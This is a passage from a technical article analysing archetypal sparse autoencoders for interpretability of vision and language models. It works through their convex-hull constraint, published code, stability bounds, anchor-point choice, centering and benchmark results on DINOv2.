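### Letting atoms leave the hull

The hull of the centroids is smaller than the hull of the data. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAEs*, a blog post about the method, acknowledge that using centroids loses some coverage. To recover part of it, they give each atom a small shift of its own:

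$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \|\Lambda_j\| \le \delta \ \text{ for every atom } j.$$

This is the relaxed archetypal SAE, or RA-SAE. Training adjusts the shifts along with the mixing weights, and $\delta$ caps the length of each shift. Setting $\delta = 0$ gives the A-SAE.

For DINOv2 with 3,840 atoms, the parts of an RA-SAE are as follows.

| Part | Rows × columns | Entries | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
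| Encoder weights | 768 × 3,840 | 2.9 million | Learned, as in any SAE |
| Mixing weights $W$ | 3,840 × 32,000 | 123 million | Learned |
| Shifts $\Lambda$ | 3,840 × 768 | 2.9 million | Learned |
| Anchor points $C$ | 32,000 × 768 | 24.6 million | Fixed |
| Dictionary $D$ | 3,840 × 768 | 2.9 million | Recalculated from $W$, $C$ and $\Lambda$ at every step |

The cap in the paper's text differs from the one in its code. In the text, the cap is $\|\Lambda\|_2^2 \le \delta$, which limits a squared length and applies to the whole matrix. The code limits the unsquared length of each row, which is also how Brzozowski and Chung write the constraint. For a single row, the two rules are the same at $\delta = 1$, the default. At $\delta = 0.01$, which is also used in the experiments, the squared rule would allow a shift of length 0.1, ten times what the code allows.

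Since $\delta$ is an absolute distance, its effect depends on the scale of the data. If every coordinate has variance 1, a 768-dimensional activation has a typical length of about 28, so a shift of length 1 is small. On activations with a different scale, the same $\delta$ could have almost no effect or loosen the constraint a lot.

### What the published code does

Fel and colleagues print the dictionary as a short Python class for PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks. When the program creates the dictionary, it sets up three matrices:

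- $C$ goes into a buffer, PyTorch's term for numbers that belong to the model but that the optimizer leaves alone.
- $W$ starts as an identity matrix with $m$ rows. Row $j$ has a 1 in column $j$ and zeros everywhere else, so atom $j$ starts exactly on the $j$-th centroid.
- $\Lambda$ starts at zero.

With 3,840 atoms and 32,000 centroids, the first 3,840 centroids become the starting atoms. The other 28,160 start with zero weight in every atom but can gain weight later. The encoder still starts from random weights, but two runs that use the same $C$ start with the same dictionary. This shared starting dictionary became the central objection to the method in 2026.

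Initializing $W$ as the identity matrix keeps the atoms from all starting very close together, near the mean of the centroids. They would start there if every row had random weights spread over all 32,000 centroids, because each atom would then be an average of nearly all the centroids.

Each time the SAE decodes a batch, the code goes through the same sequence:

1. Apply a ReLU to $W$, which sets negative weights to zero.
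2. Divide each row by its sum, so that the weights add up to one.
3. Store the result as the new $W$.
4. Measure the length of each row of $\Lambda$ and multiply the row by $\min(1, \delta / \|\Lambda_j\|)$. Rows within the limit stay as they are, and longer ones shrink to length $\delta$.
5. Calculate $D = WC + \Lambda$.
6. Return the reconstruction $ZD$.

The first four steps run with gradient tracking switched off. They correct $W$ and $\Lambda$ after the previous optimizer step, and the gradient then flows only through steps 5 and 6. The identity start depends on this. PyTorch treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero, so if the gradient had to pass through the ReLU in step 1, a weight of exactly zero could never grow, and every atom would stay on its first centroid apart from the small shift in $\Lambda$. A softmax, the usual alternative for keeping weights positive, never produces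 exact zeros, so it couldn't start at the identity matrix.

The gradient has a simple reading. Let $r_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$ be the part of activation $t$ that the reconstruction misses, and let $c_i$ be the $i$-th anchor point. Gradient descent changes the weight of anchor point $i$ in atom $j$ in proportion to

$$\sum_t Z_{tj}\,(r_t \cdot c_i).$$

An anchor point gains weight in an atom if it points toward what is missing from the inputs that use the atom, and loses weight if it points the other way.

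The paper contains two versions of the code. The short one in the main text leaves out step 3 and builds $D$ from a cleaned copy of $W$ that carries no gradient, so taken literally it would never train the mixing weights. The longer one in the appendix stores the cleaned weights and does train them, but it needs at least as many anchor points as atoms. Otherwise the surplus rows of $W$ contain only zeros and step 2 divides zero by zero. Step 4 also divides zero by zero if $\delta$ and a row of $\Lambda$ are both zero, so the strict A-SAE has to leave $\Lambda$ out.

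The released library's examples build 10,000 atoms from 1,000 or 2,000 points, so it presumably handles the empty rows differently from the paper. By default, it also adds a learned positive number that multiplies the dictionary, which the documentation describes as moving the atoms from the convex hull to the conic hull. In a strict A-SAE, the codes could already compensate for this change in length, so the multiplier adds no new directions, though it may make training easier by giving the atoms a convenient size. The Kempner Institute's *Archetypal Sparse Autoencoders (TopK & Jump)*, a second documentation page, describes ready-made versions for the two sparsity rules that work with the usual training functions unchanged.

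### One update by hand

Take three anchor points in two dimensions, (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4). Their convex hull is a triangle. Suppose that an optimizer step has left one atom with the weights (0.9, 0.3, −0.2), which already sum to one but include a negative number. Steps 1 and 2 give

$$(0.9,\ 0.3,\ -0.2) \;\to\; (0.9,\ 0.3,\ 0) \;\to\; (0.75,\ 0.25,\ 0),$$

and the mixture is

$$0.75\,(4, 0) + 0.25\,(0, 4) = (3, 1).$$

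This point lies on the edge of the triangle between the first two anchor points. In an A-SAE it would be the finished atom.

In an RA-SAE the atom also has a shift. Let $\delta = 0.5$ and suppose the optimizer has left the shift at (0.6, −0.8). Its length is 1, twice the limit, so step 4 halves it to (0.3, −0.4), and the atom becomes

$$(3, 1) + (0.3, -0.4) = (3.3,\ 0.6).$$

The two coordinates add up to 4 along the nearest edge of the triangle. The atom's coordinates add up to 3.9, so it lies just outside the triangle, about 0.07 from the edge. Most of the shift was along the edge, but the atom's direction still turned by about 8 degrees, and direction determines which activations an SAE atom can help to reconstruct.

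Fel and colleagues describe steps 1 and 2 as a projection onto the simplex, but these steps don't find the nearest valid row of weights, which is (0.8, 0.2, 0) and gives the atom (3.2, 0.8). The difference matters less in an SAE than in archetypal analysis, because dividing by the row sum only shortens the mixture, and a larger code can compensate for that. Before the division, the weights (0.9, 0.3, 0) give (3.6, 1.2), which points in the same direction as the final atom, (3, 1).

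### How much of archetypal analysis remains

Fel and colleagues keep only one of the two sets of weighted averages in Cutler and Breiman's method, the one that defines the atoms. The codes are sparse and, as in convex NMF, can be any non-negative size. Nothing therefore pushes the atoms toward the extremes of the data, which makes the name "archetypal" somewhat misleading.

The relaxation also differs from Mørup and Hansen's, which only moves an archetype toward or away from the origin. With their $\delta$ at 0.5, the atom (3, 1) could move anywhere between (1.5, 0.5) and (4.5, 1.5). An SAE can get the same effect by changing a code. The shift in an RA-SAE can go in any direction, so it can change the atom's direction as well as its length.

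The final version of the paper, published at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025, discusses some of these differences in a new appendix. Fel and colleagues explain there that they want stable dictionaries with consistent meanings and aren't trying to approximate archetypal analysis. The construction, the code, the comparison of anchor points and the squared limit on $\Lambda$ are unchanged from the preprint. They now also name their library, Overcomplete, as the software that trained all the SAEs. The preprint credits the hull constraint with improving stability, and the abstract in the official proceedings adds "plausibility," the researchers' term for how well atoms line up with the directions a classifier uses.

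### Choosing the anchor points

The anchor points determine the hull, so a poor choice limits every atom. Fel and colleagues compared five ways of reducing the data to a small set of points:

- **K-means** keeps the centroid of each cluster.
- **Local outlier factor** compares how crowded the surroundings of a point are with those of its neighbors.
- **Isolation forest** splits the data at random until points are alone. Unusual points usually need fewer splits.
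- **One-class SVM** draws a boundary around the regions where data are dense.
- **A hull in fewer dimensions** reduces the activations to their ten main directions of variation with PCA, calculates the convex hull there, and keeps the points at its corners.

They tested these on DINOv2 with a strict A-SAE, so no shift could make up for badly placed anchor points. K-means performed best.

The method is limited to ten dimensions because the hull of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions can have on the order of $n^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ faces. That is $n^5$ in ten dimensions, which is already a lot for a large dataset, and $n^{384}$ in 768. But a point can be extreme in one of the 758 discarded dimensions and look ordinary in the ten that are kept, so the method misses many of the hull's corners.

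Fel and colleagues say that k-means produces points that stay inside the convex hull and capture the most frequent patterns. The second property is the more convincing explanation for the result. The first can't explain it, because any activation taken from the dataset is also inside the hull. K-means minimizes squared error summed over all activations, so common patterns dominate the sum and centroids end up in the middle of them. Few activations would use an outlier as an atom, because outliers are by definition far from most of the data.

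Using centroids fits poorly with the theory behind the method, which relies on extreme points. If $C$ contains all the extreme points of the data, replacing $A$ with $C$ loses nothing. But averaging pulls centroids inward, away from the extremes. Suppose the anchor point (4, 0) in the example is the average of two activations, (3, 1) and (5, −1). Every mixture of the three anchor points has a non-negative second coordinate, and so does every reconstruction with non-negative codes. An A-SAE's closest reconstruction of (5, −1) is therefore (5, 0), an error of 1. In an RA-SAE with $\delta = 0.5$, an atom near (4, 0) can tilt downward by about 7 degrees, which reduces the error to 0.37. A shift of about 0.8 would eliminate the error.

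The loss is more or less serious depending on where the data lie relative to the origin. In the example, all the data lie on one side of it. When the data surround the origin, non-negative combinations of a few well-spread anchor points can reach every direction, and the missing corners matter much less. According to the paper, the researchers standardized each coordinate of the activations, which would put the mean at the origin. Brzozowski and Chung found no centering or standardization in the public notebook or the library, so it isn't clear whether the data in the published experiments surrounded the origin.

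The comparison of anchor points is also weaker evidence against extreme points than it appears. Fel and colleagues say the local outlier factor helps remove rare cases, and the one-class SVM filters outliers and keeps representative points. Used this way, neither method selects extreme points. Of the five methods, only the ten-dimensional hull is clearly meant to, and it covers a small part of the space.

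The identity initialization places each atom on an anchor point, so changing $C$ changes both the hull and the starting dictionary. K-means centroids are a good dictionary even before training, because each one approximates a whole cluster of activations. They may have performed best because they gave training a better start, a better hull, or both. Separating these effects would require starting every version from the same atoms, for example from a dictionary that lies inside all five hulls.

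### Do free atoms drift away from the data?

Fel and colleagues give a reason to expect trouble when nothing ties the atoms to the data. In their blog post they call the resulting directions "floating." The argument in the paper starts from the squared error $\|A - ZD\|_F^2$. For given codes, gradient descent moves the dictionary in the direction

$$Z^\top A - Z^\top Z D.$$

The first term is a sum of activations weighted by their codes. Since the codes are non-negative, it pulls each atom toward the conic hull of the data. The second term contains the dictionary, which started as random numbers. Fel and colleagues argue that this term pushes atoms away from the data and can dominate when the codes vary enough. They also say it depends entirely on the random seed, and suggest, without proof, that this could explain why a small change in the starting point or the data leads to a different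 dictionary.

A small example supports part of the argument. Take two activations, (1, 2) and (4, 1). The first uses only atom 1, with a code of 1. The second uses both atoms, each with a code of 1. The only dictionary that reconstructs both exactly is

$$D_1 = (1, 2), \qquad D_2 = (4, 1) - (1, 2) = (3, -1).$$

Atom 2 has a negative coordinate and neither activation does, so the atom is outside their conic hull. This happens because the two atoms fire together, which affects the gradient through the second term. Free atoms can therefore leave the region of the data, as Fel and colleagues claim.

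Atom 2, the difference between two activations, may still be correct. If the network represents some property by adding (3, −1) to whatever else is present, then (3, −1) is the right direction for that property, even though no activation points that way. An A-SAE built from these two activations couldn't represent the property with a single atom.

The claim about the seed doesn't hold up. With the codes fixed, finding the best dictionary is an ordinary least-squares problem. As long as no atom's codes duplicate a combination of the others', it has a single solution,

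$$D = (Z^\top Z)^{-1} Z^\top A,$$

and the starting dictionary doesn't appear in it. Gradient descent reaches that solution from anywhere. In the example, if each step moves the dictionary by half of $Z^\top A - Z^\top Z D$, the distance between any two runs falls below 2% of its initial value within 20 steps. The second term is responsible for this, since it is the only one that differs between the two runs. It erases the random start instead of preserving it. (This leaves out the rule that atoms must have length one, as the original argument does when it splits the gradient.)

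The seed matters because the codes come from an encoder that also starts from random weights, and the early codes determine which inputs train which atom. The codes appear in both terms, so the "data-anchored" first term depends on the seed as much as the second does. If the data are centered, the conic hull includes every direction the data span, so the first term doesn't confine an atom to part of the space.

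Constraining the atoms doesn't remove the second term either. The gradient for $\Lambda$ equals the gradient for a free dictionary, and the gradient for $W$ is that gradient multiplied by $C^\top$. The hull limits how far the atoms can move, but the encoder can still lead two training runs toward different atoms inside it.

Fel and colleagues' measurements allow a more direct test. They measured each atom's distance from the data as one minus its cosine similarity to the closest activation, then averaged this over the dictionary. The table shows their results for DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms.

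| Method | Are the atoms free? | Distance from data | Stability | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | Yes | 0.551 | 0.542 | 0.895 |
| ReLU + L1 SAE | Yes | 0.451 | 0.710 | 0.839 |
| Semi-NMF | Yes | 0.430 | 0.925 | 0.674 |
| RA-SAE | No | 0.060 | 0.927 | 0.893 |

Free atoms end up much farther from the data than the atoms of an RA-SAE. But semi-NMF, which also has free atoms and which Fel and colleagues also trained by gradient descent, is nearly as far from the data as the ReLU SAE and about as stable as the RA-SAE. Distance from the data therefore doesn't necessarily make a dictionary unstable. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because semi-NMF also has no trained encoder and reconstructs the activations much less well. Still, its stability without a trained encoder is consistent with the algebra, in which the seed's influence comes through the codes.

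## What the constraint guarantees and which directions an atom can take

The appendix to the archetypal SAE paper contains four propositions about dictionaries of the form $D = WA$. They concern how much the dictionary can change when the data change, its rank, its distance from the data, and the reconstructions it can produce. Fel and colleagues use them to explain why archetypal dictionaries should be more stable and closer to the data than free ones. All four are correct for the strict A-SAE, but the bounds on change and rank hold about equally well for an ordinary SAE.

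### The stability bound

Suppose two data matrices $A$ and $A'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Let $D = WA$ and $D' = W'A'$ be archetypal dictionaries with $m$ atoms each. Then

$$\|D - D'\|_F \le \sqrt{m}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{m}\,\min(\|A\|_F, \|A'\|_F).$$

The proof splits the difference into two parts:

$$D - D' = W(A - A') + (W - W')A'.$$

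The first part is the effect of changing the data while keeping the mixing weights fixed, and it shrinks with $\varepsilon$. The second is the effect of changing the mixing weights. The proposition assumes nothing about how $W'$ relates to $W$, so the proof bounds this part by its worst case, which doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. Two training runs on identical data have $\varepsilon = 0$, but the bound still allows their dictionaries to differ by up to $2\sqrt{m}\,\|A\|_F$.

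This limit is very loose. If every activation has length one, $\|A\|_F$ is $\sqrt{n}$. An average of length-one vectors is never longer than one, so two atoms are at most 2 apart and two dictionaries at most $2\sqrt{m}$ apart. For 3,840 atoms, this simple bound is about 124. With DINOv2's 250 million activations, the proposition's limit is about 2 million.

In fact, the length of the atoms is enough to prove the whole proposition. Let $R$ and $R'$ be the lengths of the longest data points in $A$ and $A'$. No atom can be longer than the longest point in its mixture, so

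$$\|D - D'\|_F \le \sqrt{m}\,(R + R') \le \sqrt{m}\,(\|A\|_F + \|A'\|_F),$$

and since the two norms differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the right-hand side is no larger than Fel and colleagues' bound. They argue that a free dictionary has no comparably simple bound. But their own definition of a standard SAE fixes every atom at length one, which gives $2\sqrt{m}$ for any data and any seed.

The convex-hull constraint does not force runs to agree, as the centered unit square from archetypal analysis shows. Two runs that end on different diagonals have a stability of 0, even though their dictionaries differ by only about 1.4 in Frobenius norm, well within the proposition's bound of 4.

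A bound that shrinks with the change in the data needs an assumption that singles out one solution. Javadi and Montanari (2017), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization via Archetypal Analysis*, proved such a bound for a relative of archetypal analysis that lets archetypes leave the data's hull but penalizes their distance from it. They assume that every data point is a mixture of $r$ true archetypes plus an error of length at most $\eta$. They also assume uniqueness: any other set of archetypes whose hull contains the error-free data must lie farther from the data, by a margin that depends on a constant $\gamma$. If $\eta$ is small enough, the total squared distance from the true archetypes to the nearest estimated ones is at most

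$$\text{constant} \times \frac{r^5 \eta^2}{\gamma^2},$$

where the constant depends on the geometry of the data. Halving the errors cuts this limit to a quarter. The best case is $\gamma = 1$, which holds when every archetype also occurs as a data point.

This theorem doesn't carry over to SAEs. It concerns the exact optimum of a non-convex problem, and it requires codes that sum to one and data whose convex hull contains an $(r - 1)$-dimensional ball. With 3,840 atoms, the ball would have 3,839 dimensions, but the activations have only 768.

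### Rank and distance from the data

The rank of a matrix is the number of dimensions its rows span. Fel and colleagues prove that the rank of $D$ can't exceed the rank of $A$, and they expect this to encourage simpler, more structured dictionaries. But a matrix with 768 columns can't have a rank above 768, so the bound matters only if the activations span fewer than 768 dimensions. Even then, pointing a free atom outside those dimensions has no benefit.

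On DINOv2, the RA-SAE had a stable rank (a smoother version of rank) of 5.9, compared with 141.6 for a TopK SAE. The bound cannot explain this difference in structure, because it is 768 for both. Semi-NMF, whose atoms are unconstrained, had a stable rank of 5.4.

The bound on an atom's distance from the data (one minus its best cosine with an activation) does depend on the hull. Fel and colleagues assume that all activations have length one and that the activations in any one atom's mixture are at right angles to each other. Under these assumptions,

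$$\text{distance}(D_j) \le 1 - \max_i W_{ji}.$$

An atom with 90% of its weight on one activation is within 0.1 of the data. For an equal mixture of 100 activations, the bound is 0.99, which barely restricts the atom.

The published method can't satisfy the right-angle assumption. At most 768 vectors can be mutually perpendicular in 768 dimensions, but with 250 million activations and 32,000 clusters, a typical centroid is the mean of about 7,800 activations. Even an atom equal to one such centroid therefore violates the assumption. If the formula applied anyway, the largest weight on any one activation would be about 1/7,800 and the bound would be 0.9999.

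A better bound doesn't need the assumption. Since $D_j$ is a weighted average of activations $x_i$, its squared length is a weighted average of the products $x_i \cdot D_j$:

$$\|D_j\|^2 = \sum_i W_{ji}\,(x_i \cdot D_j) \le \max_i\,(x_i \cdot D_j).$$

Dividing by $\|D_j\|$ shows that the atom has a cosine similarity of at least $\|D_j\|$ with some activation, so its distance from the data is at most $1 - \|D_j\|$. This is never weaker than the original bound. For 100 perpendicular activations in equal parts it gives 0.90, which is the exact distance. (If activations have lengths up to $R$, the bound becomes $1 - \|D_j\|/R$.)

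Only long atoms have to be close to some activation. The hull contains both long and short atoms, and a larger code value can make up for a shorter atom. Whether an A-SAE's atoms stay near the data therefore depends on which kind training produces.

### Centering and the cone

The remaining proposition is that every atom lies in the convex hull of the data and every reconstruction lies in the conic hull. Substituting $D = WA$ gives $ZD = (ZW)A$. All entries of $Z$ and $W$ are non-negative, so those of $ZW$ are too, and each reconstruction is a non-negative combination of activations. The same holds if anchor points $C$ from inside the hull replace $A$.

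K-means centroids miss the data's extreme points, which determine the hull. Choosing 32,000 actual activations would miss most of them too, since in high dimensions almost every point is extreme. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, studied how often a new data point falls inside the convex hull of the existing ones. For points spread evenly over a ball in $d$ dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only when there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ existing points, or roughly $5 \times 10^{112}$ for $d = 768$.

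They found the same pattern in ImageNet photographs, which they turned into vectors of 512 numbers using an image classifier, ResNet-18. They then kept a random subset of those numbers. When they kept ten, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the million training images, but only 1% did when they kept 30. Using all 512 numbers could not raise that share, because a point inside the full hull is also inside the hull for any subset of them.

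Losing extreme points makes the convex hull smaller, but it doesn't necessarily remove any directions. For k-means centroids this depends on whether the data are centered, meaning that their mean is at the origin. Let cluster $i$ contain $n_i$ activations and have centroid $c_i$. Multiplying each centroid by its cluster size gives back the sum of the cluster's activations, so

$$\sum_i n_i c_i = \sum_t x_t = n\bar{x}.$$

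On centered data this is zero. Any centroid can then move to the other side of the equation:

$$-c_j = \sum_{i \ne j} \frac{n_i}{n_j}\, c_i.$$

The right-hand side is a non-negative combination of centroids, so the conic hull contains the negative of every centroid. Any linear combination of centroids can therefore be written as a non-negative combination of centroids and their negatives. The conic hull is thus the centroids' whole linear span, which is normally all 768 dimensions.

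This is a case of a classical result, restated by Mondal, Han and colleagues (2026) in *The geometry and classification of positive frames*. For vectors that span a space, three conditions are equivalent: their non-negative combinations reach every point of the space, some combination with strictly positive weights equals zero, and the origin lies in the interior of their convex hull.

The third condition implies that, on centered data, the A-SAE's strict hull constraint doesn't rule out any TopK SAE. If the origin is in the interior of the hull, so is a small ball around it. We can shrink the unit-length atoms of any ordinary TopK SAE to the radius of that ball and scale up the encoder's weights and biases by the same factor. Every atom is then a valid mixture of anchor points. All the codes grow by that factor too, so TopK selects the same atoms and the reconstruction is unchanged.

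In practice some of these atoms would be extremely short. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 1 along a direction in which the k-means clusters don't differ systematically. If each centroid averages 7,800 activations, a typical centroid is only about 0.01 from the origin in that direction, and the farthest of 32,000 centroids is about 0.05 away. A mixture of centroids can't be farther out than the farthest one, so an atom in that direction would need a code of at least 100 to contribute 5 units to a reconstruction. Its mixing weights would also have to be finely balanced, because small errors in them would change the direction of such a short atom a lot.

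Training may rarely find such atoms. Brzozowski and Chung centered their activations but got an R² of only 0.76 on Pythia with the hull constraint, compared with 0.91 for an SAE with the same starting dictionary and no constraint. They attribute the lower R² to a smaller set of allowed dictionaries. But centering leaves all directions available, so the more likely cause is that the mixing weights make good dictionaries harder to reach by gradient descent.

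Without centering, the cone can restrict which directions an atom can take. Under a test from Mondal and colleagues, the origin is in the interior of the hull only if, along every direction, some vectors have a positive component and others a negative one. If all the centroids have a positive component along the mean, so does every mixture of them, and no atom can point the other way.

Brzozowski and Chung measured an average cosine similarity between centroids of 0.298 on DINOv2 and 0.362 on Pythia before centering, and about zero afterward. They describe the uncentered centroids as lying in a narrow cone around the mean. For a large set of unit vectors, the average cosine with their common direction is about the square root of the average pairwise cosine. Applied to their measurements, this gives 0.55 for DINOv2 and 0.60 for Pythia, or angles of about 57 and 53 degrees. The cone is therefore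 fairly wide, but if the angles don't vary much, it still excludes more than half of all directions.

An A-SAE can't build an atom in the direction (3, −1) from the activations (1, 2) and (4, 1), but it can if the activations are centered first. Subtracting their mean, (2.5, 1.5), gives (−1.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5), and the second points in the direction (3, −1). Centering can therefore let an atom represent a feature that is a difference between activations, provided that the decoder adds the mean back as a bias.

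### How far the shift can turn an atom

In an RA-SAE, if an atom's mixture has length $\ell$ and the limit $\delta$ on its shift is smaller than $\ell$, the largest possible change of direction is

$$\theta_{\max} = \arcsin(\delta / \ell).$$

If $\delta$ is larger than $\ell$, the atom can point anywhere.

| Length of the mixture | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.02° | 0.2° | 2.0° |
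| 10 | 0.06° | 0.6° | 5.7° |
| 2 | 0.3° | 2.9° | 30° |
| 0.5 | 1.1° | 11.5° | any direction |

The first row of the table is typical of a standardized DINOv2 activation. Centroids are shorter because averaging cancels part of the variation, and mixtures of centroids can be much shorter than the centroids themselves. An equal mixture of 100 perpendicular centroids of length 20 has length 2. With 400 centroids, the length is 1, so the default $\delta$ of 1 can turn the atom almost 90 degrees.

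On centered data, giving each centroid a weight of $n_i/n$ makes the mixture exactly zero, so the shift alone determines the atom's direction. An RA-SAE with any positive $\delta$ can copy an ordinary TopK SAE this way, even if the centroids don't span the whole space, and the constraint doesn't prevent training from reaching that solution. However, the identity initialization places atoms on centroids, far from this solution, and RA-SAE atoms did end up close to the data in Fel and colleagues' measurements.

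When the hull excludes the origin, every mixture is at least as long as the distance $h$ from the origin to the hull, so the shift can turn an atom by at most $\arcsin(\delta/h)$. The relaxation therefore has the least effect on atom directions where the cone restricts them, and the most on centered data, where all directions are already available.

### Parent and child features

Features often form families, such as fruit and its children apple, banana and pear. An SAE may represent a family with one shared atom instead of giving each child its own, a problem called feature absorption. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculated when absorption gives a lower loss than separate atoms and argued that archetypal SAEs are especially prone to it.

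Their model has a parent direction $v$ and $K$ children,

$$u_i = v + \alpha r_i,$$

where $v$ and the residuals $r_i$ all have length one and are at right angles to each other. Each child is active independently with probability $p$, and an activation is the sum of its active children. The cost of a representation is its squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for every non-zero code.

If $k$ children are active, giving each its own atom costs $\lambda k$, with no error. Using only the parent atom $v$ costs $\lambda$ for the single code, plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$ for the missing residuals. The parent is cheaper once $\lambda$ exceeds

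$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

For archetypal SAEs, Zhang and colleagues add a heuristic. They assume that a weighted average of samples can't be a pure child, and that the closest available atom contains some of the siblings' residuals, on the order of $\alpha/\sqrt{K}$. Representing the children separately then has an error of $\alpha^2 k^2 / K$, which lowers the threshold to

$$\lambda_c^{\text{Arc}} = \frac{\alpha^2 k\,(1 - k/K)}{k - 1}.$$

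With eight children, two of which are active, and $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.375, so a lower penalty is enough to favor a shared atom. The difference disappears as the number of children grows.

The assumption fails in their own model, which uses $p = 0.3$ and 20,000 samples per setting. In a family of eight, a given child is active alone with probability $0.3 \times 0.7^7$, or about 2.5%. Roughly 500 samples therefore equal the pure child, which makes it a data point and a valid atom. Pure children do become rare in larger families. With 32 children, the expected number of samples with a given child alone is 0.1. But the heuristic gets the trend backward, because under it contamination shrinks as families grow.

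The atom that an A-SAE can't have in this model is the pure parent. Every activation is a sum of children, and any non-negative combination of children includes some of their residuals. The closest available direction to $v$ is the average of all the children,

$$w = v + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_i r_i,$$

which contains residuals of total length $\alpha/\sqrt{K}$, the amount that Zhang and colleagues assigned to the child atoms.

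This is an advantage for absorption. With $k$ children active, the best reconstruction from $w$ alone is $kw$, and its error is $\alpha^2 k(1 - k/K)$, less than the error from $v$. Comparing this error with the loss from using exact child atoms gives the archetypal threshold above. But an ordinary SAE can also use $w$, and training would favor $w$ over $v$ for the same reason. The formula is right for this model, but it applies to both free and archetypal dictionaries. Zhang and colleagues report that their synthetic tests confirmed the lower threshold, but this calculation predicts a lower threshold even without a hull constraint.

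Reducing the data to centroids is a better reason to expect absorption. With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the squared distance between a lone apple and a lone banana is $2\alpha^2 = 0.5$, while the squared distance between a lone apple and an apple with a banana is $1 + \alpha^2 = 1.25$. If k-means has too few centroids, it will tend to merge siblings first. In the extreme case, it groups samples only by the number of active children, $k$. Each group's centroid is then $kw$, so all the centroids lie on one line through the origin, and no mixture of them can separate the children. Centering would leave them on the same line. A family of eight has only 256 possible combinations, so 256 centroids could keep every pure child, but real activations contain many other features that also take up centroids.

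Zhang and colleagues also report, in a figure caption and one remark, that an archetypal SAE "collapses" on activations from Pythia 160M. They fed the SAE single child words, recorded the most active atom for each, and calculated the share of words in a family whose top atom was the family's most common one. This share was 1, so all the words in a family had the same top atom.

This fits absorption, but it would also happen if one atom near the mean were the most active for every word, regardless of its family. Uncentered activations would make that more likely. Checking whether different families share the same top atom would help separate the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues had also found the measure unreliable on ordinary SAEs, where they predicted a negative correlation with the theoretical threshold but got +0.41, largely because small families score higher by chance.

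## 2025 results: agreement between runs and reconstruction on vision models

Fel and colleagues tested archetypal SAEs on five image models: DINOv2, SigLIP, ViT, ConvNeXt and ResNet50. Their main result is that an RA-SAE reconstructs activations about as well as a TopK SAE, while its dictionary varies far less between runs. The figures for DINOv2, the model they report in most detail, support this. But other figures from the same experiment suggest that an RA-SAE's atoms resemble one another, and resemble whole activations more than parts of them. Both affect how much the agreement between runs matters.

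### Four runs on ImageNet

One epoch (a full pass over the ImageNet photographs) covers about 250 million tokens for DINOv2, at 196 tokens per image, and just over 60 million for ConvNeXt, at 49 per image. Training lasted 50 epochs, or 12.5 billion tokens for DINOv2, counting repeats. Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion in their language-model runs, so too little training probably doesn't explain why ordinary SAEs differ between runs here.

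The default of five atoms per dimension gives ConvNeXt 10,240 atoms. The detailed comparison on DINOv2 uses 2,000 atoms instead of the default 3,840. The RA-SAE uses the TopK rule, so it has the same sparsity as the TopK SAE.

Fel and colleagues measured stability over four runs with different random seeds, on four of the models and at five levels of sparsity. Ordinary SAEs had the lowest reconstruction error and the lowest stability, while the two NMF methods had the highest of both. The archetypal SAE came close to the ordinary SAEs on reconstruction and to the NMF methods on stability. For runs with 5% or 10% of the dataset changed, Fel and colleagues report "a similar trend" without separate figures.

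The paper doesn't say whether the four runs shared one set of anchor points $C$ or each computed its own. Brzozowski and Chung, who audited the public code, describe $C$ as computed once and shared. If so, the RA-SAE runs started from identical dictionaries, while the TopK runs started from unrelated ones. The missing detail also matters for the data perturbation test. If $C$ was computed from the full dataset, every perturbed run still had the same anchor points, which made the test easier than it sounds.

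### The comparison on DINOv2

In the detailed comparison, 90% of the codes are zero, so about 200 of the 2,000 atoms are active for each token. This is dense for an SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs on GPT-2, for example, used 64 active codes.

| Method | R² | Stability | Distance from data | Dead atoms | Stable rank | Effective rank | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU + L1 SAE | 0.839 | 0.710 | 0.451 | 0% | 86.8 | 363 | 0.838 |
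| TopK SAE | 0.895 | 0.542 | 0.551 | 0% | 141.6 | 372 | 0.728 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.899 | 0.539 | 0.551 | 0% | 128.0 | 371 | 0.560 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.674 | 0.925 | 0.430 | 6.4% | 5.38 | 186 | 0.999 |
| Convex NMF | 0.555 | 0.933 | 0.087 | 3.1% | 6.65 | 289 | 0.999 |
| RA-SAE | 0.893 | 0.927 | 0.060 | 2% | 5.89 | 310 | 0.973 |

The RA-SAE's R² is 0.002 lower than the TopK SAE's, and its stability is 0.385 higher. Convex NMF is slightly more stable than the RA-SAE but explains only 55% of the variance. Among the ordinary SAEs, the ReLU design is the most stable and has the lowest R², the same trade-off that Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2.

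Dead atoms contribute at most 0.02 to the RA-SAE's stability score. An atom that never fires gets no gradient, so it would match itself perfectly in two runs with the same starting dictionary, but only 2% of the RA-SAE's atoms, about 40, are dead.

RA-SAE atoms have an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with their nearest activation, compared with 0.45 for TopK atoms. Fel and colleagues treat this closeness as a sign that a concept is grounded in the data. However, SAEs assume that each activation is a sum of several features, so a single feature needn't resemble the activations it contributes to.

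The squared cosine between an atom and an activation is the share of the activation's squared length that lies along the atom. For the nearest activation, that share is about 20% for a typical TopK atom and about 88% for a typical RA-SAE atom. The RA-SAE atoms therefore look more like complete activations than like components of them, as one would expect from mixtures of centroids that stay close to a single centroid. This resemblance makes an atom easy to illustrate with an example image, but it doesn't show that the network uses the atom's direction as a unit.

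### What the strict constraint costs

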